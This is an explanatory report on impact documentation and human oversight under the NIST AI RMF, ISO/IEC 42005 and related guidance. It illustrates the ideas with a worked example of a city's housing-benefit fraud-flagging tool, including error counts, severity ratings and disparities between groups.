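# Impact documentation and human oversight in AI risk management frameworks

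## The frameworks, their status and their vocabulary

An AI risk management framework is a guide to finding, judging and reducing the harm that an organisation's AI systems may cause. Standards bodies write these guides for companies, public agencies and anyone else who builds, buys or uses AI. The main one in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish international standards on the same subject. Much of this guidance concerns documenting how an AI system may affect people and deciding which humans oversee the system and what powers they have.

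Congress directed NIST to produce its framework in a 2020 law, and the agency released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after public workshops and two rounds of comment on drafts. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) defines an AI system as any machine-based system that pursues given objectives by generating outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This definition covers chatbots and much simpler tools. Suppose a city uses software to read applications for housing benefit, a payment towards rent, and flag some of them for a fraud check before any money goes out. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the company that built the software is the developer.

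### What a voluntary framework requires

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and is meant to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". Its core is 72 short statements, called subcategories, each describing an outcome that an organisation may choose to pursue. Map 3.5 is typical: "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented", in line with the organisation's own policies. NIST does not specify how many reviewers a system needs or what share of its mistakes they should catch. A city with one part-time reviewer and a city with a trained team of ten could both truthfully report achieving Map 3.5, so long as each had defined, assessed and documented its arrangement.

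A city has to follow Map 3.5 only if a law, a contract or a certificate obliges it to. For example, if the city's contract obliges the developer to record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, in the words of Map 5.1, a developer who skips the record is in breach. Statutes can also give organisations a reason to adopt a framework without compelling them. Where nothing obliges an organisation to follow a framework, "required" can only mean what it has to do before it can honestly claim a given outcome.

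In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that contains the subcategories, NIST accepts that some organisations will select a few of them while others apply them all, so an outsider learns rather little from the statement "We follow the AI RMF". NIST's remedy is the profile, a description of how the framework applies to one setting. An organisation can draw up a Current Profile of what it does now and a Target Profile of what it wants to achieve, and then plan how to close the gap, though NIST prescribes no template for either. NIST also writes profiles of its own. According to its landing page for the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*, it released one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

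### The four functions and the Playbook

NIST groups the 72 subcategories under four functions.

| Function | Work it covers | Subcategories | Where impacts and oversight come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, training and accountability across the organisation | 19 | 3.2: policies on oversight roles; 4.2: documenting and communicating impacts |
| Map | The purpose, setting and likely effects of a system | 18 | 3.5: oversight processes; 5.1: likelihood and magnitude of each impact |
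| Measure | Tests, metrics and monitoring | 22 | 1.2: checks on whether existing controls work; 3.3: channels for complaints and appeals |
| Manage | Priorities, responses and recovery | 13 | 1.2: ranking risks by impact and likelihood; 2.4: responsibility for switching a system off |

Govern applies across the other three functions. Once an organisation has its policies and roles in place, NIST expects most users to start with Map and continue to Measure or Manage, but it allows any order and expects them to return to earlier functions. The functions depend on each other mainly for information. The city's staff would use Map to record what the fraud tool is for, who will work with it and how a wrong flag affects an applicant. They should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, they choose metrics for the risks listed under Map, starting with the most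 significant, and record any risk that they cannot or will not measure. Under Manage, they decide again whether the tool should proceed, and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk.

The impact record matters so much in the AI RMF because the later stages depend on it. If nobody at the Map stage thinks of the applicant whose rent falls due during the fraud check, nobody picks a metric for late rent, and the managers have no late-rent risk to rank. NIST provides some ways to catch missed impacts later. Measure 3.1 covers tracking unanticipated risks, and Measure 3.3 covers letting affected communities report problems and appeal. Both depend largely on experience with a system in use, by which time some applicants have already missed a rent payment.

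NIST's companion AI RMF Playbook offers organisations more concrete help by suggesting actions for each subcategory. Like the framework, the Playbook is optional, and users may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them. NIST does not expect them to read all of it. An auditor who treated the Playbook as a checklist would be misusing it, and an organisation that had carried out every suggestion would still have to show that it had achieved the subcategory's outcome.

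### Which version is current

Version 1.0 is the current text, but NIST is replacing it. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST records in a notice above the online text. The instruction does not mention impact records or human oversight, but Govern 3.2, on roles for human oversight, is part of Govern 3, a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Deleting the whole category would remove the oversight outcome too. Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 are more directly exposed, since they concern the diversity of the teams that do the mapping and so, in part, who is present when risks are identified.

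NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI, so the title alone does not imply a narrower subject. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses the term too. Under the numbering rule NIST adopted in 2023, a new first digit marks a major revision. Version 1.0 remains current until the new framework is final, and the Playbook will follow then. This report uses the subcategory numbers of version 1.0.

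### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO and IEC cover the subject in several documents. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers the management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work as a whole. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on impact assessment, which means both the process of identifying, rating and recording a system's impacts and the resulting document. It is intended for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release, with updates as needed (ISO, 2025).

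Of the three, only ISO/IEC 42001 is open to certification, because it contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. Guidance gives an auditor nothing definite to pass or fail. The online reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists ISO/IEC 42001 as the certifiable complement to NIST's framework. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, and does not establish that the city's fraud tool treats applicants well.

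An organisation can use both families. NIST publishes crosswalks that align the AI RMF with international standards, and it took several of its definitions from ISO. The AI RMF is free to download, while ISO sells the 39-page ISO/IEC 42005 for 181 Swiss francs. That price is small for a software company but an obstacle for a tenant who wants to know what the city should have written down.

### Risk, impact and harm

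NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure" of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Multiplying the two is the simplest way to combine them, but NIST does not require this or any other formula. An impact is a consequence, good or bad, and harm is a negative impact. NIST counts impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society. Its chart of possible harms, which the online summary *Framing AI risks* reproduces, therefore includes both damage to a person's rights or safety and damage to a company's reputation. ISO describes the focus of ISO/IEC 42005 more narrowly, as effects on individuals, groups or society at large.

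Affected people are those for whom a system's outputs have consequences, whether or not they use it. NIST includes people affected only indirectly and notes that affected people do not necessarily interact with the system. The city's benefits officers use the fraud tool, while the affected people include every applicant, the applicant's children and perhaps the landlord, none of whom interacts with it.

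Putting all harms on one list can hide a difference that matters a great deal for impact records: a risk to the organisation and an impact on a person may come from the same event and still be very different in size. Take some invented figures. The city receives 10,000 applications a year and the tool flags 1,000. Officers find fraud in 200 of these and stop payments worth €3,000 each, a saving of €600,000. The other 800 applicants are honest, and wait six weeks for their money. If one in a hundred of them wins compensation of €2,000, the city can expect to pay

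800 × 0.01 × €2,000 = €16,000 a year.

This is small compared with the saving, so a finance department would rank the risk low. Suppose 40 of the same 800 households lose their homes because the rent was late. The city's accounts include their loss only to the extent that they claim compensation. If half as many people claim, perhaps because the forms are hard to follow, the city's expected cost drops to €8,000, but 40 households still lose their homes.

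Ordinary corporate risk management makes this calculation from the organisation's side. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin about separate draft guidance on enterprise technology risk, describes expressing risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them. That is sensible for a budget, but an impact assessment also has to describe the event from the household's side, in terms of missed rent and lost tenancies.

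NIST observes that managing the risk of a system that takes over human work requires some baseline, so the 40 households should also be compared with the number who lost their homes when officers picked files by hand. If those officers delayed 600 honest applicants a year, then on the same assumptions 30 households lost their homes, and the tool accounts for ten more. If they delayed 1,000, the tool is an improvement. NIST concedes that such baselines are difficult to systematise, because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

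### Risk tolerance and what remains after controls

Risk tolerance is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation has decided to accept. NIST describes it as a "readiness to bear the risk" in pursuit of objectives, and leaves the level to the organisation, subject to law and sector norms. That description fits a company risking its own money better than it fits the city, which sets the tolerance while the applicants bear most of the harm. NIST says that development and deployment should stop safely if severe harm is already occurring, significant negative impacts are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk. Below that limit, the AI RMF gives no numerical threshold that the city could use to decide whether 40 lost homes are too many. Many organisations turn their tolerance into risk tiers. They assign each system to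 a tier based on its possible harm, and the tier determines which controls the system must have.

Inherent risk is the risk before controls such as human review are counted, and residual risk is what remains after them. NIST's chapter on framing risk uses ISO's definition of residual risk, which is risk that remains after treatment, but Manage 1.4 describes it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this could exclude a risk that the organisation has reduced but not removed. The ISO wording is safer, and the difference matters considerably for the city because review by officers will stop some wrongful delays and miss others, and applicants need to know about the ones it misses.

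### Human oversight

Human oversight means monitoring by people, called overseers, who can understand, question, correct or stop a system. It is the control that organisations most often place between a system and the people it affects. NIST also uses "oversight" for the work of boards and senior managers, who answer for the organisation as a whole, so a commitment to "oversight" in a document may refer only to that work. A director who reads a quarterly report on a fraud detection tool, for example, cannot step in when the tool wrongly flags a particular application.

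NIST describes arrangements that range from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system may decide alone, pass a decision to a human expert, or serve as an additional opinion for a person who decides. Some systems may need no oversight, and NIST's example is a model that improves video compression. Practitioners say a human is "in the loop" when no output takes effect until a person approves it, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An override is a human decision that replaces or cancels the system's output. If the city suspends payment as soon as the tool flags an application, an officer who looks at the file a week later is on the loop for the suspension, but may be in the loop for the final decision on fraud.

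An overseer who can override an AI system may still not do so. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and often perceive them as more objective than humans. The resulting tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it is called automation bias. In 2023, NIST listed the extent of people's power and incentive to challenge an AI system's output as a topic for further study. It also suggested that collecting data on how often and why people overrule systems in actual use might be useful.

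## What an impact assessment records

An impact assessment first describes the system and the setting in which it will work, then lists what the system may do to people and what the organisation plans to do about it. ISO/IEC 42005 covers this documentation in clause 6. The free preview from ISO/IEC (2025) shows the headings, along with annexes that contain a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an example template.

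The description of the system comes first because a team must know who will use it, and for what, before it can say whom a mistake would hurt. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) reports that teams often find even this first step difficult. To understand the effects of one use, people may have to combine information from separate assessments of models, systems and algorithms.

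NIST has no impact assessment form. It divides the same information among the subcategories of its Map function, and *Map*, a chapter of the NIST Playbook, suggests what to document for each. Companies have written their own forms, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a detailed public example. The matches below are approximate because NIST describes outcomes, while the other two describe parts of a document.

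| Field | ISO/IEC 42005 | AI RMF | Microsoft's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended uses | 6.3.1–6.3.4 | Map 1.1 | 1.3–1.5, 1.8, 2.1 |
| Unintended uses | 6.3.5 | Map 1.1, Map 2.2 | 3.1, 3.2 |
| Data and model | 6.4, 6.5 | Map 2.2 | 3.3, 4.1, 4.2 |
| Deployment setting | 6.6 | Map 1.1 | 1.6, 1.7, 2.8 |
| Directly affected and other parties | 6.7 | Map 1.1 | 2.2–2.4 |
| Benefits and harms | 6.8.2 | Map 5.1 | 2.2, 5.1 |
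| Failures and foreseeable misuse | 6.8.3 | Map 3.2 | 3.4, 3.5 |
| Measures | 6.9 | Manage function | 5.1 |

### Purpose and intended uses

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), which accompanies the template, defines an intended use by who uses the system, for what task and where. A system whose main feature is identifying people from a face scan could have two intended uses, such as letting staff into an office and personalising a visit to a hotel lobby. Teams answer a separate set of questions for each use, because different tasks are likely to cause different harms.

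Suppose the city with the fraud tool now receives 20,000 applications for housing benefit a year, twice the earlier number. The tool scores each application and flags 2,000. A flag stops payment until an officer checks the file. The city records the tool's purpose as finding fraud before any money goes out. It records one intended use, in which benefits officers at the housing office rely on the flags to choose which applications to check.

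Besides the system's purpose, Map 1.1 covers the laws and norms that apply, what users expect, and the assumptions behind the project. NIST also suggests looking for alternatives that do not involve AI, and Microsoft asks for evidence that the system is better than other ways of solving the same problem. The city can start by comparing its tool with random selection. Of its 20,000 applications, 800 (4%) are fraudulent, so officers who picked 2,000 files at random would find about 80 frauds on average. The tool's 2,000 flags include 600 frauds. That is much better than chance, but the city would still have to compare the tool with experienced officers choosing files by hand.

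None of this justifies stopping payment immediately. Officers could check the same 2,000 files while payments continued, then try to recover the money from the 600 fraudulent applicants. They would not recover all of it, which is the argument for stopping payment. But flagging a file and stopping payment are separate decisions, and a record that describes both as "the tool" hides the fact that stopping payment does most of the harm to honest applicants.

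### Unintended uses and foreseeable misuse

Microsoft's guide uses the example of an invented hospital system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay. Staff are meant to use the predictions to allocate beds. An insurer could also use them to refuse payment for longer stays. Microsoft would class this as an unsupported use, meaning a foreseeable use that the team did not design or test for. Hacking into the system to change nurses' shifts would be misuse. Microsoft tells teams to list every use they can think of, however outlandish, before sorting them into these categories.

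ISO/IEC 42005 places unintended uses with the description of the system and foreseeable misuse later, under the same heading as failures. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. The city's housing department might, in good faith, use old flags to decide who gets a council flat. A manager short of money in December might lower the tool's threshold so that more payments stop until January. Most people would call the first an unintended use and the second misuse, but the city should record both even if its staff disagree about the labels, because either could leave honest people without housing.

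Misuse can also be accidental. An officer who reads a flag as proof of fraud is misusing the tool, and this is probably the most likely misuse on the city's list.

### Data and model

The ISO/IEC headings list information about data separately from data quality, and the models an organisation uses separately from their development. A deployer that bought its system will need the developer's help with much of this. NIST advises organisations to treat a supplier that prevents or hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk, so if the city's developer refuses to describe its training data, the assessment should record that refusal.

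Map 2.2 concerns a system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. The fraud tool's main limit comes from its training data, the city's past fraud checks, which contain only the fraud that officers looked for and found. The tool has therefore learned to predict which applications resemble those that officers caught, which is only a proxy for fraud. If officers used to check one district more than others, the tool will probably flag that district more too. Similarly, in Microsoft's hospital example, patients on low incomes may have left early in the past because they could not afford to stay, so the system could predict short stays for such patients even when they are severely ill.

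The record also needs the tool's results, preferably as counts.

| Applications a year | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Honest | 1,400 | 17,800 | 19,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

A developer could truthfully advertise this tool as 92% accurate, since it handles 600 + 17,800 = 18,400 of the 20,000 applications correctly. But a tool that never flagged anyone would be 96% accurate, since it would be right about all 19,200 honest applicants. It is more useful here to know that this tool catches 600 of the 800 frauds (75%) and flags 1,400 of the 19,200 honest applicants (about 7%), so 70% of the people it flags are honest.

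The record should explain how the city estimated the 200 missed frauds, because nobody normally investigates unflagged applications. The city could estimate the number by checking a random sample. If officers examined 900 of the 18,000 unflagged files, they would expect to find ten frauds, and multiplying by 20 would give 200. By chance they could easily find five or fifteen, which would put the estimate at 100 or 300. Leaving out the sample size makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

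### The setting and the people in it

Under deployment environment, ISO/IEC 42005 has one heading for geographical area and languages and another for complexity and constraints. Microsoft's form has similar items, and teams use it to classify the environment as simple, moderately complex or complex. In a complex environment, inputs vary widely in quality and the people making decisions may be short of time. The city fits this description because applicants write in several languages, some attach photographs of crumpled payslips, and officers have a backlog. As a result of the backlog, a check takes six weeks, while applicants' rent is due every month.

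ISO/IEC then divides interested parties into those the system affects directly and others. Microsoft divides them slightly differently, defining direct stakeholders as people who interact with the system but also including people the system evaluates, who may never use it. According to Microsoft's guide, the category matters little as long as the team thinks of the people. The guide lists ten prompts to help with this, including end users, people the system makes predictions about, people who can shut it down, malicious actors, family members, bystanders and communities.

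How finely a team divides these groups affects what it finds. In the hospital example, the team lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery. Staff are under more stress in emergencies, and the model predicts less accurately because some emergency patients arrive without a medical history. The city has a similar reason to list newcomers separately from long-term residents if its tool has less information about newcomers and makes more mistakes with them. A single entry for "applicants" would hide any difference in accuracy between the two groups.

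### Benefits, harms and failures

Microsoft calls the table of stakeholders, benefits and harms one of the most important elements of the assessment. The city's main entries might look like this.

| Party | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants with a flag, 1,400 a year | None from the flag | Six weeks without benefit, rent arrears, loss of the home, the stigma of a fraud check |
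| Honest applicants without a flag, 17,800 a year | Faster payment, if officers check fewer files | Little direct harm |
| Children of flagged applicants | None | Less money for food, a change of school if the family has to move |
| Landlords | None | Late rent |
| Benefits officers | A shorter list of files to check | Blame for delays that the tool caused |
| The city and its taxpayers | 600 frauds stopped before payment | 1,400 checks that find nothing, 200 frauds paid, compensation claims |

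Map 5.1 lists evidence that an organisation can use to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact: the expected use of the system, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed it, and other data. This evidence varies in strength. The city has counted its 1,400 wrong flags, but would have to infer evictions from court records or another city's experience. It should record the source beside each figure so that whoever rates the impacts later can tell measurements from estimates.

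An assessment should record failures separately, because a system can cause harm both by working as designed and by going wrong. ISO/IEC 42005 combines failures with foreseeable misuse. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, a summary from the British technology trade association techUK, describes this part as an analysis of systemic failures and misuse scenarios. Microsoft asks about false positives and false negatives. For the city, a false positive is an honest applicant whom the tool flags, and a false negative is a fraud that it misses. If the average fraud costs €3,000, as before, the 200 missed frauds cost €600,000 a year. The 1,400 honest households that the tool flags each wait six weeks, or 8,400 weeks in total. An outage is a third kind of failure. If payments depend on a score, nobody gets paid until the tool is working again.

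Map 3.2 covers the potential costs of such errors, expressly including non-monetary ones, so the 8,400 weeks belong there even if nobody can put a price on them. The Playbook offers four questions about impacts that are not obvious, and the city can answer them for a false positive.

- Who could be harmed? The applicant, anyone else in the household, and the landlord.
- What could be harmed? The tenancy, the household's credit record, and the applicant's willingness to claim benefits again.
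- When could harm arise? On the first rent day after the flag, which may be a week away.
- How could harm arise? Through the rule that a flag stops payment, and through the backlog that makes the check slow.

The answer on timing is the most useful for the city. A correction in week six restores the money, but too late to prevent a landlord from starting eviction proceedings in week four. A record with a single line for "wrong flags" could easily leave this out.

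### Measures

The last heading in clause 6 covers measures to address harms and benefits. Microsoft's form has a row for each harm. One column gives the matching goal in the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook, and another gives the team's initial ideas for addressing the harm. Those ideas can only be preliminary, since Microsoft expects reviews and approvals before development begins.

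The city could list three measures for its 1,400 false positives. It could keep paying until an officer has confirmed the suspicion, which would remove the delay but let some fraudulent payments through. It could make emergency loans to applicants whose rent is due. Or it could hire enough officers to finish each check within a week, which would reduce the waiting from 8,400 household-weeks to 1,400. A reader would learn almost nothing from the entry "human review", because the city already has human review that takes six weeks.

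Microsoft's form also has a question about the role of people, and for each intended use, teams select one of five options, ranging from troubleshooting after an alert to approving every output. The fraud tool does not fit a single option, since an officer approves the finding of fraud but not the stop. If the city selected the option for human approval, it would give the false impression that an officer approves the stop too.

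### Who completes the record, and when it changes

The team building a system completes Microsoft's assessment. The guide recommends holding at least one session for each activity and inviting team members with different expertise. It does not require the team to consult affected people, although it accepts focus groups and conversations with stakeholders as evidence that a system suits its purpose. The form lists its reviewers at the start, and at least the product manager must verify that it is complete. Some uses also go to the company's Office of Responsible AI, including any that could affect a person's access to housing or welfare benefits, as the fraud tool would.

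Microsoft tells teams to review and update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. The city would need another rule, because its tool's effects can change without a new release. If officers fall behind and a check takes ten weeks instead of six, the same 1,400 flags make honest households wait a total of 14,000 weeks.

One completed copy of the form shows how much its contents depend on the people filling it in. In 2024 Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, prepared a public pilot of GovGPT, a chatbot that answers questions using government websites. In *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland warned that the chatbot could give incorrect or conflicting information, and that people might spread false outputs to defame others. Microsoft tells teams to list in the summary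 every harm they have identified, but this summary lists only biased information. Whitman and colleagues also classed the environment as simple, which Microsoft illustrates with a controlled research setting, although anyone in New Zealand would be able to use the chatbot.

Officials released the form under New Zealand's Official Information Act but withheld its table of stakeholders and harms as "free and frank opinions". The sign-off box is empty, but an unfilled placeholder elsewhere suggests that the released copy was a draft, so someone may still have approved the assessment, and the summary may have improved later. Even so, the example shows that a team can identify a harm on one page and leave it out of the page that reviewers are most likely to read.

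Microsoft's practice has changed since it published the template. In April 2025, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft still used impact assessments alongside methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It has since rebuilt the standard the template supported. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift from assessments at a single point in time towards continuous governance, with separate chapters for developing and deploying AI. The 2022 form is therefore better evidence of what a thorough template contains than of how Microsoft works today.

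### Harms that the record misses

A team can only record the harms it thinks of. Microsoft tries to help teams think of more with prompts, such as imagining a very negative news story about the system, but the people answering them usually know their own part of the process best. NIST says impacts are hard to anticipate partly because the many people and organisations that contribute to an AI system often cannot see or control one another's work.

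Suppose that the city's school meals office gives free lunches to children whose parents receive housing benefit, and its software checks the payment list every week. When a flag from the fraud tool stops a payment, the child also loses the free lunch. Neither office knows about the other's software, so even a careful brainstorm by either one could miss the connection. NIST's suggestion under Map 2.2 to document whether other systems depend on this one's output would help. NIST also suggests having a team independent of design and development assess the impacts. If mapping the risks proves prohibitively difficult, an organisation may consider not deploying the system.

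Some effects on communities are also hard to see, because they appear only when many cases are counted together. Microsoft includes communities in its prompts, but it has teams consider the harms to one stakeholder at a time. Suppose that 2,000 of the city's honest applicants live in one district and that the tool flags 420 of them, or 21%. In the rest of the city it flags 980 of 17,200, or just under 6%. The citywide rate is still 7%, and an officer who opened any one of the 420 files would see an ordinary mistake.

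The problem is much bigger for the district as a whole. Landlords there may learn that tenants on housing benefit often pay late and stop accepting them, including those who were never flagged. Some eligible people may decide not to apply, and even a perfect review of all 20,000 applications would not find them. The city could detect the uneven flags by counting them by district, but it would have to look outside its own data to learn about the people who did not apply.

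General-purpose models are also hard to assess because their developers do not know most of the uses. NIST notes that an open-ended chatbot on the public internet has many risks that are hard to map, whereas a chatbot that gives template answers along a fixed path is much easier to assess. Microsoft's guide lets teams working on platform technology list one or a few example uses, and describe stakeholders as broadly as "end user" if they cannot be more specific. This is reasonable for the developer, who would otherwise have to write an extremely long document. But if the fraud tool relies on a general-purpose model to read applicants' letters, the model developer's assessment may not mention housing benefit or anyone who could lose a home.

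The city's assessment has to fill that gap, but the city probably knows the least about the model. Modern applications also combine several models with outside tools and data, and Microsoft said in its 2026 report that it now considers static assessments less effective at dealing with the interactions between them. An up-to-date assessment of each component could still miss a harm that arises only from the combination.

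### Whether people can use a finished record

An impact assessment is of little help if readers cannot find or understand the harms it records. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a short, visual alternative to the usual report. They first held three focus groups with 12 people, who wanted information on data, models, benefits, risks and ways to report problems. The resulting card puts this information under short headings, with each risk beside its mitigation and a grid showing whom it affects.

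The researchers then ran an online study with 235 people in the United States, of whom 65 were AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. The study used two hypothetical systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each participant read a card about one system and a full report about the other, and after each document wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

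| Group | Average score with report | Average score with card | Average time with report | Average time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The improvement was large, about one point or more on a five-point scale in every group, and people also took less time. In a regression that controlled for the system, the group and the participants' expertise, the card still improved the score by almost a full point. Even with the card, the public was less effective than the professionals, and some participants found it too brief for a complicated decision.

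The effect may well be smaller elsewhere. The researchers designed the card, wrote the report they compared it with, and scored the emails. Their scoring also rewarded emails that covered risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which are the card's headings, so a writer could score well by taking one point from each. Scoring the emails without knowing which document the writer had used reduces the risk of favouritism but does not remove this advantage.

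The city's record would serve readers better if it put the main facts first and in plain numbers. Bogucka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who struggle with numbers understood risks better as frequencies than as percentages. The city could write that seven of every ten people the tool flags are honest, and that a flag stops their money for six weeks. The researchers' sample cards include one for a housing benefit assistant.

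The experiment tested how well people use information about harms that is already in the document. Both the card and the report were already filled in, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a card helps a team discover the missing school lunches or the district with too many flags. Bogucka and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 AI auditing tools, which found that far fewer efforts had gone into discovering and communicating harms than into evaluating technical performance.

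## How impacts are rated and how the rating sets the level of governance

Once the city has listed the harms its fraud tool may cause, it has to decide which matter most and how much work they justify. It estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, compares the estimates with its risk tolerance, and decides whether to go ahead and with what controls. If the city rates a serious harm as minor, the mistake is hard to correct later because the city will test the tool less and check fewer cases, so it will collect less of the evidence that could show the rating was wrong.

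### From an estimate to a decision

NIST divides this work among three subcategories. Under Map 5.1, an organisation records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and under Map 1.5 it records its risk tolerance. Govern 1.3 links the two through procedures "to determine the needed level of risk management activities" based on the tolerance. Two cities with the same tool can therefore do very different amounts of work. The tool wrongly stops 1,400 payments a year, so a city that tolerates 2,000 could leave it as it is, while a city that tolerates 200 would need a much better tool or a different rule for stopping payments.

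Impact ratings can use a simple red, amber and green scale, or they can come from simulations or econometric models. NIST's Playbook suggests applying the same scale to every AI system in the organisation. Otherwise, a system that the housing office rates amber might have a worse impact than one that the parking office rates red, and a manager comparing the ratings would send testers to the wrong office.

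NIST also suggests identifying a maximum risk, above which the organisation will not deploy a system or will retire it early. It is best to set this limit before estimating the risk, because anyone who sets it afterwards can place it just above the estimate. For example, the city might decide in advance to test the tool once a year if it wrongly flags fewer than 5% of applicants (green), to test it every month if it wrongly flags 5% to 10% (amber), and not to use it if it wrongly flags more than 10% (red).

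According to NIST, the go/no-go decision after the Map stage can take stakeholders' feedback into account but should be independent of their financial or reputational interests. This is difficult for the city, because its finance department gains from stopped payments and the officials who chose the tool would be embarrassed to drop it. If the city goes ahead, the estimates from Map 5.1 also help it decide how much testing the tool needs. Later, under Measure 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that the safety risk remaining after its controls does not exceed its tolerance.

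### What makes a harm severe

A single rating for magnitude can hide the difference between a grave harm to a few people and a slight one to many. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It can distinguish the two kinds of harm because it divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility. It treats probability as a fourth variable.

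| Variable | Meaning | A wrong flag from the fraud tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is for those who suffer it | An inconvenience for a household with savings, possible eviction for one without |
| Scope | How many people suffer it, and over what period | 1,400 applicants a year, or 7,000 if the city uses the tool for five years |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, and with how much effort | Back payment restores the money, but a lost flat is hard to replace |
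| Probability | How likely the harm is | 7% of applicants receive a wrong flag |

The city could easily misjudge how reversible a harm is. The finance department sees a wrongly stopped payment as completely reversible because the city pays the full amount after six weeks, but a family that has lost its flat by then needs a new landlord, a deposit and perhaps a new school. The Council of Europe notes that delay can make a harm less reversible, and that some groups need more effort than others to recover from the same event.

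Scope includes the combined effects of several systems, such as the fraud tool and the school meals software that reacts to its flags. Each office might rate the impact of its own system as moderate, but a team using HUDERIA would consider whether the two systems together do more harm than either does alone.

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four variables. Teams may use numbers, a matrix or written rules, and the choice affects the rating. For example, if a team scores scale and scope from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, a harm that ruins a few lives (5 × 1) gets the same score as a trivial delay for thousands of people (1 × 5). The Council of Europe suggests taking account of both combinations. One solution is to give any harm with a scale of 5 a high rating, however few people it affects.

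The method also includes "zero questions" to help an organisation decide whether to build or deploy a system at all. They cover whether existing processes would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, whether the organisation has the staff and money to reduce the risks, and whether the impacts would be equitable across affected groups. The city cannot answer the last question with its overall figure of 7%.

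### Different risks for different groups

Suppose 5,000 of the city's 20,000 applicants are newcomers, about whom the tool has less information, and half of the 1,400 wrong flags go to them. The rates below are shares of all applicants in each group, and the ratings use the limits the city set in advance.

| Group | Applicants | Wrong flags | Rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 5,000 | 700 | 14% | Red |
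| Everyone else | 15,000 | 700 | 4.7% | Green |
| All applicants | 20,000 | 1,400 | 7% | Amber |

The overall rating is amber, although neither group's risk is amber. Newcomers are three times as likely as other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and their wrong-flag rate is above the limit the city set for not using the tool. A manager who saw only the bottom row would order monthly tests and let the city use the tool.

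The smaller the group, the less it affects the average. If only 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants were newcomers and both rates stayed the same, the average would be

0.05 × 14% + 0.95 × 4.7% ≈ 5.1%.

The tool would then be close to a green rating, but each newcomer would face the same risk as before. The Council of Europe uses the term "exposure" for the proportion of a group that a system harms. In its example, which is close to the city's, people of low socio-economic status may have high exposure to a model that allocates public benefits.

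Groups can also differ in how much a wrong flag hurts them. At the earlier rate, where 5% of wrongly delayed households lost their homes, 1,400 wrong flags lead to 70 lost homes. Suppose newcomers have smaller savings, so that 8% of those wrongly flagged lose their homes, compared with 2% of other wrongly flagged applicants. Then 56 newcomers and 14 others lose their homes. That is 1.1% of all newcomers and about 0.09% of everyone else, so newcomers, who are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, are twelve times as likely to lose their homes as a result.

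These figures probably understate what the risk would be without human review. The share of households that lose their homes is based on a six-week wait, which ends only because an officer checks the file. Without officers, the city would never restart the 1,400 payments.

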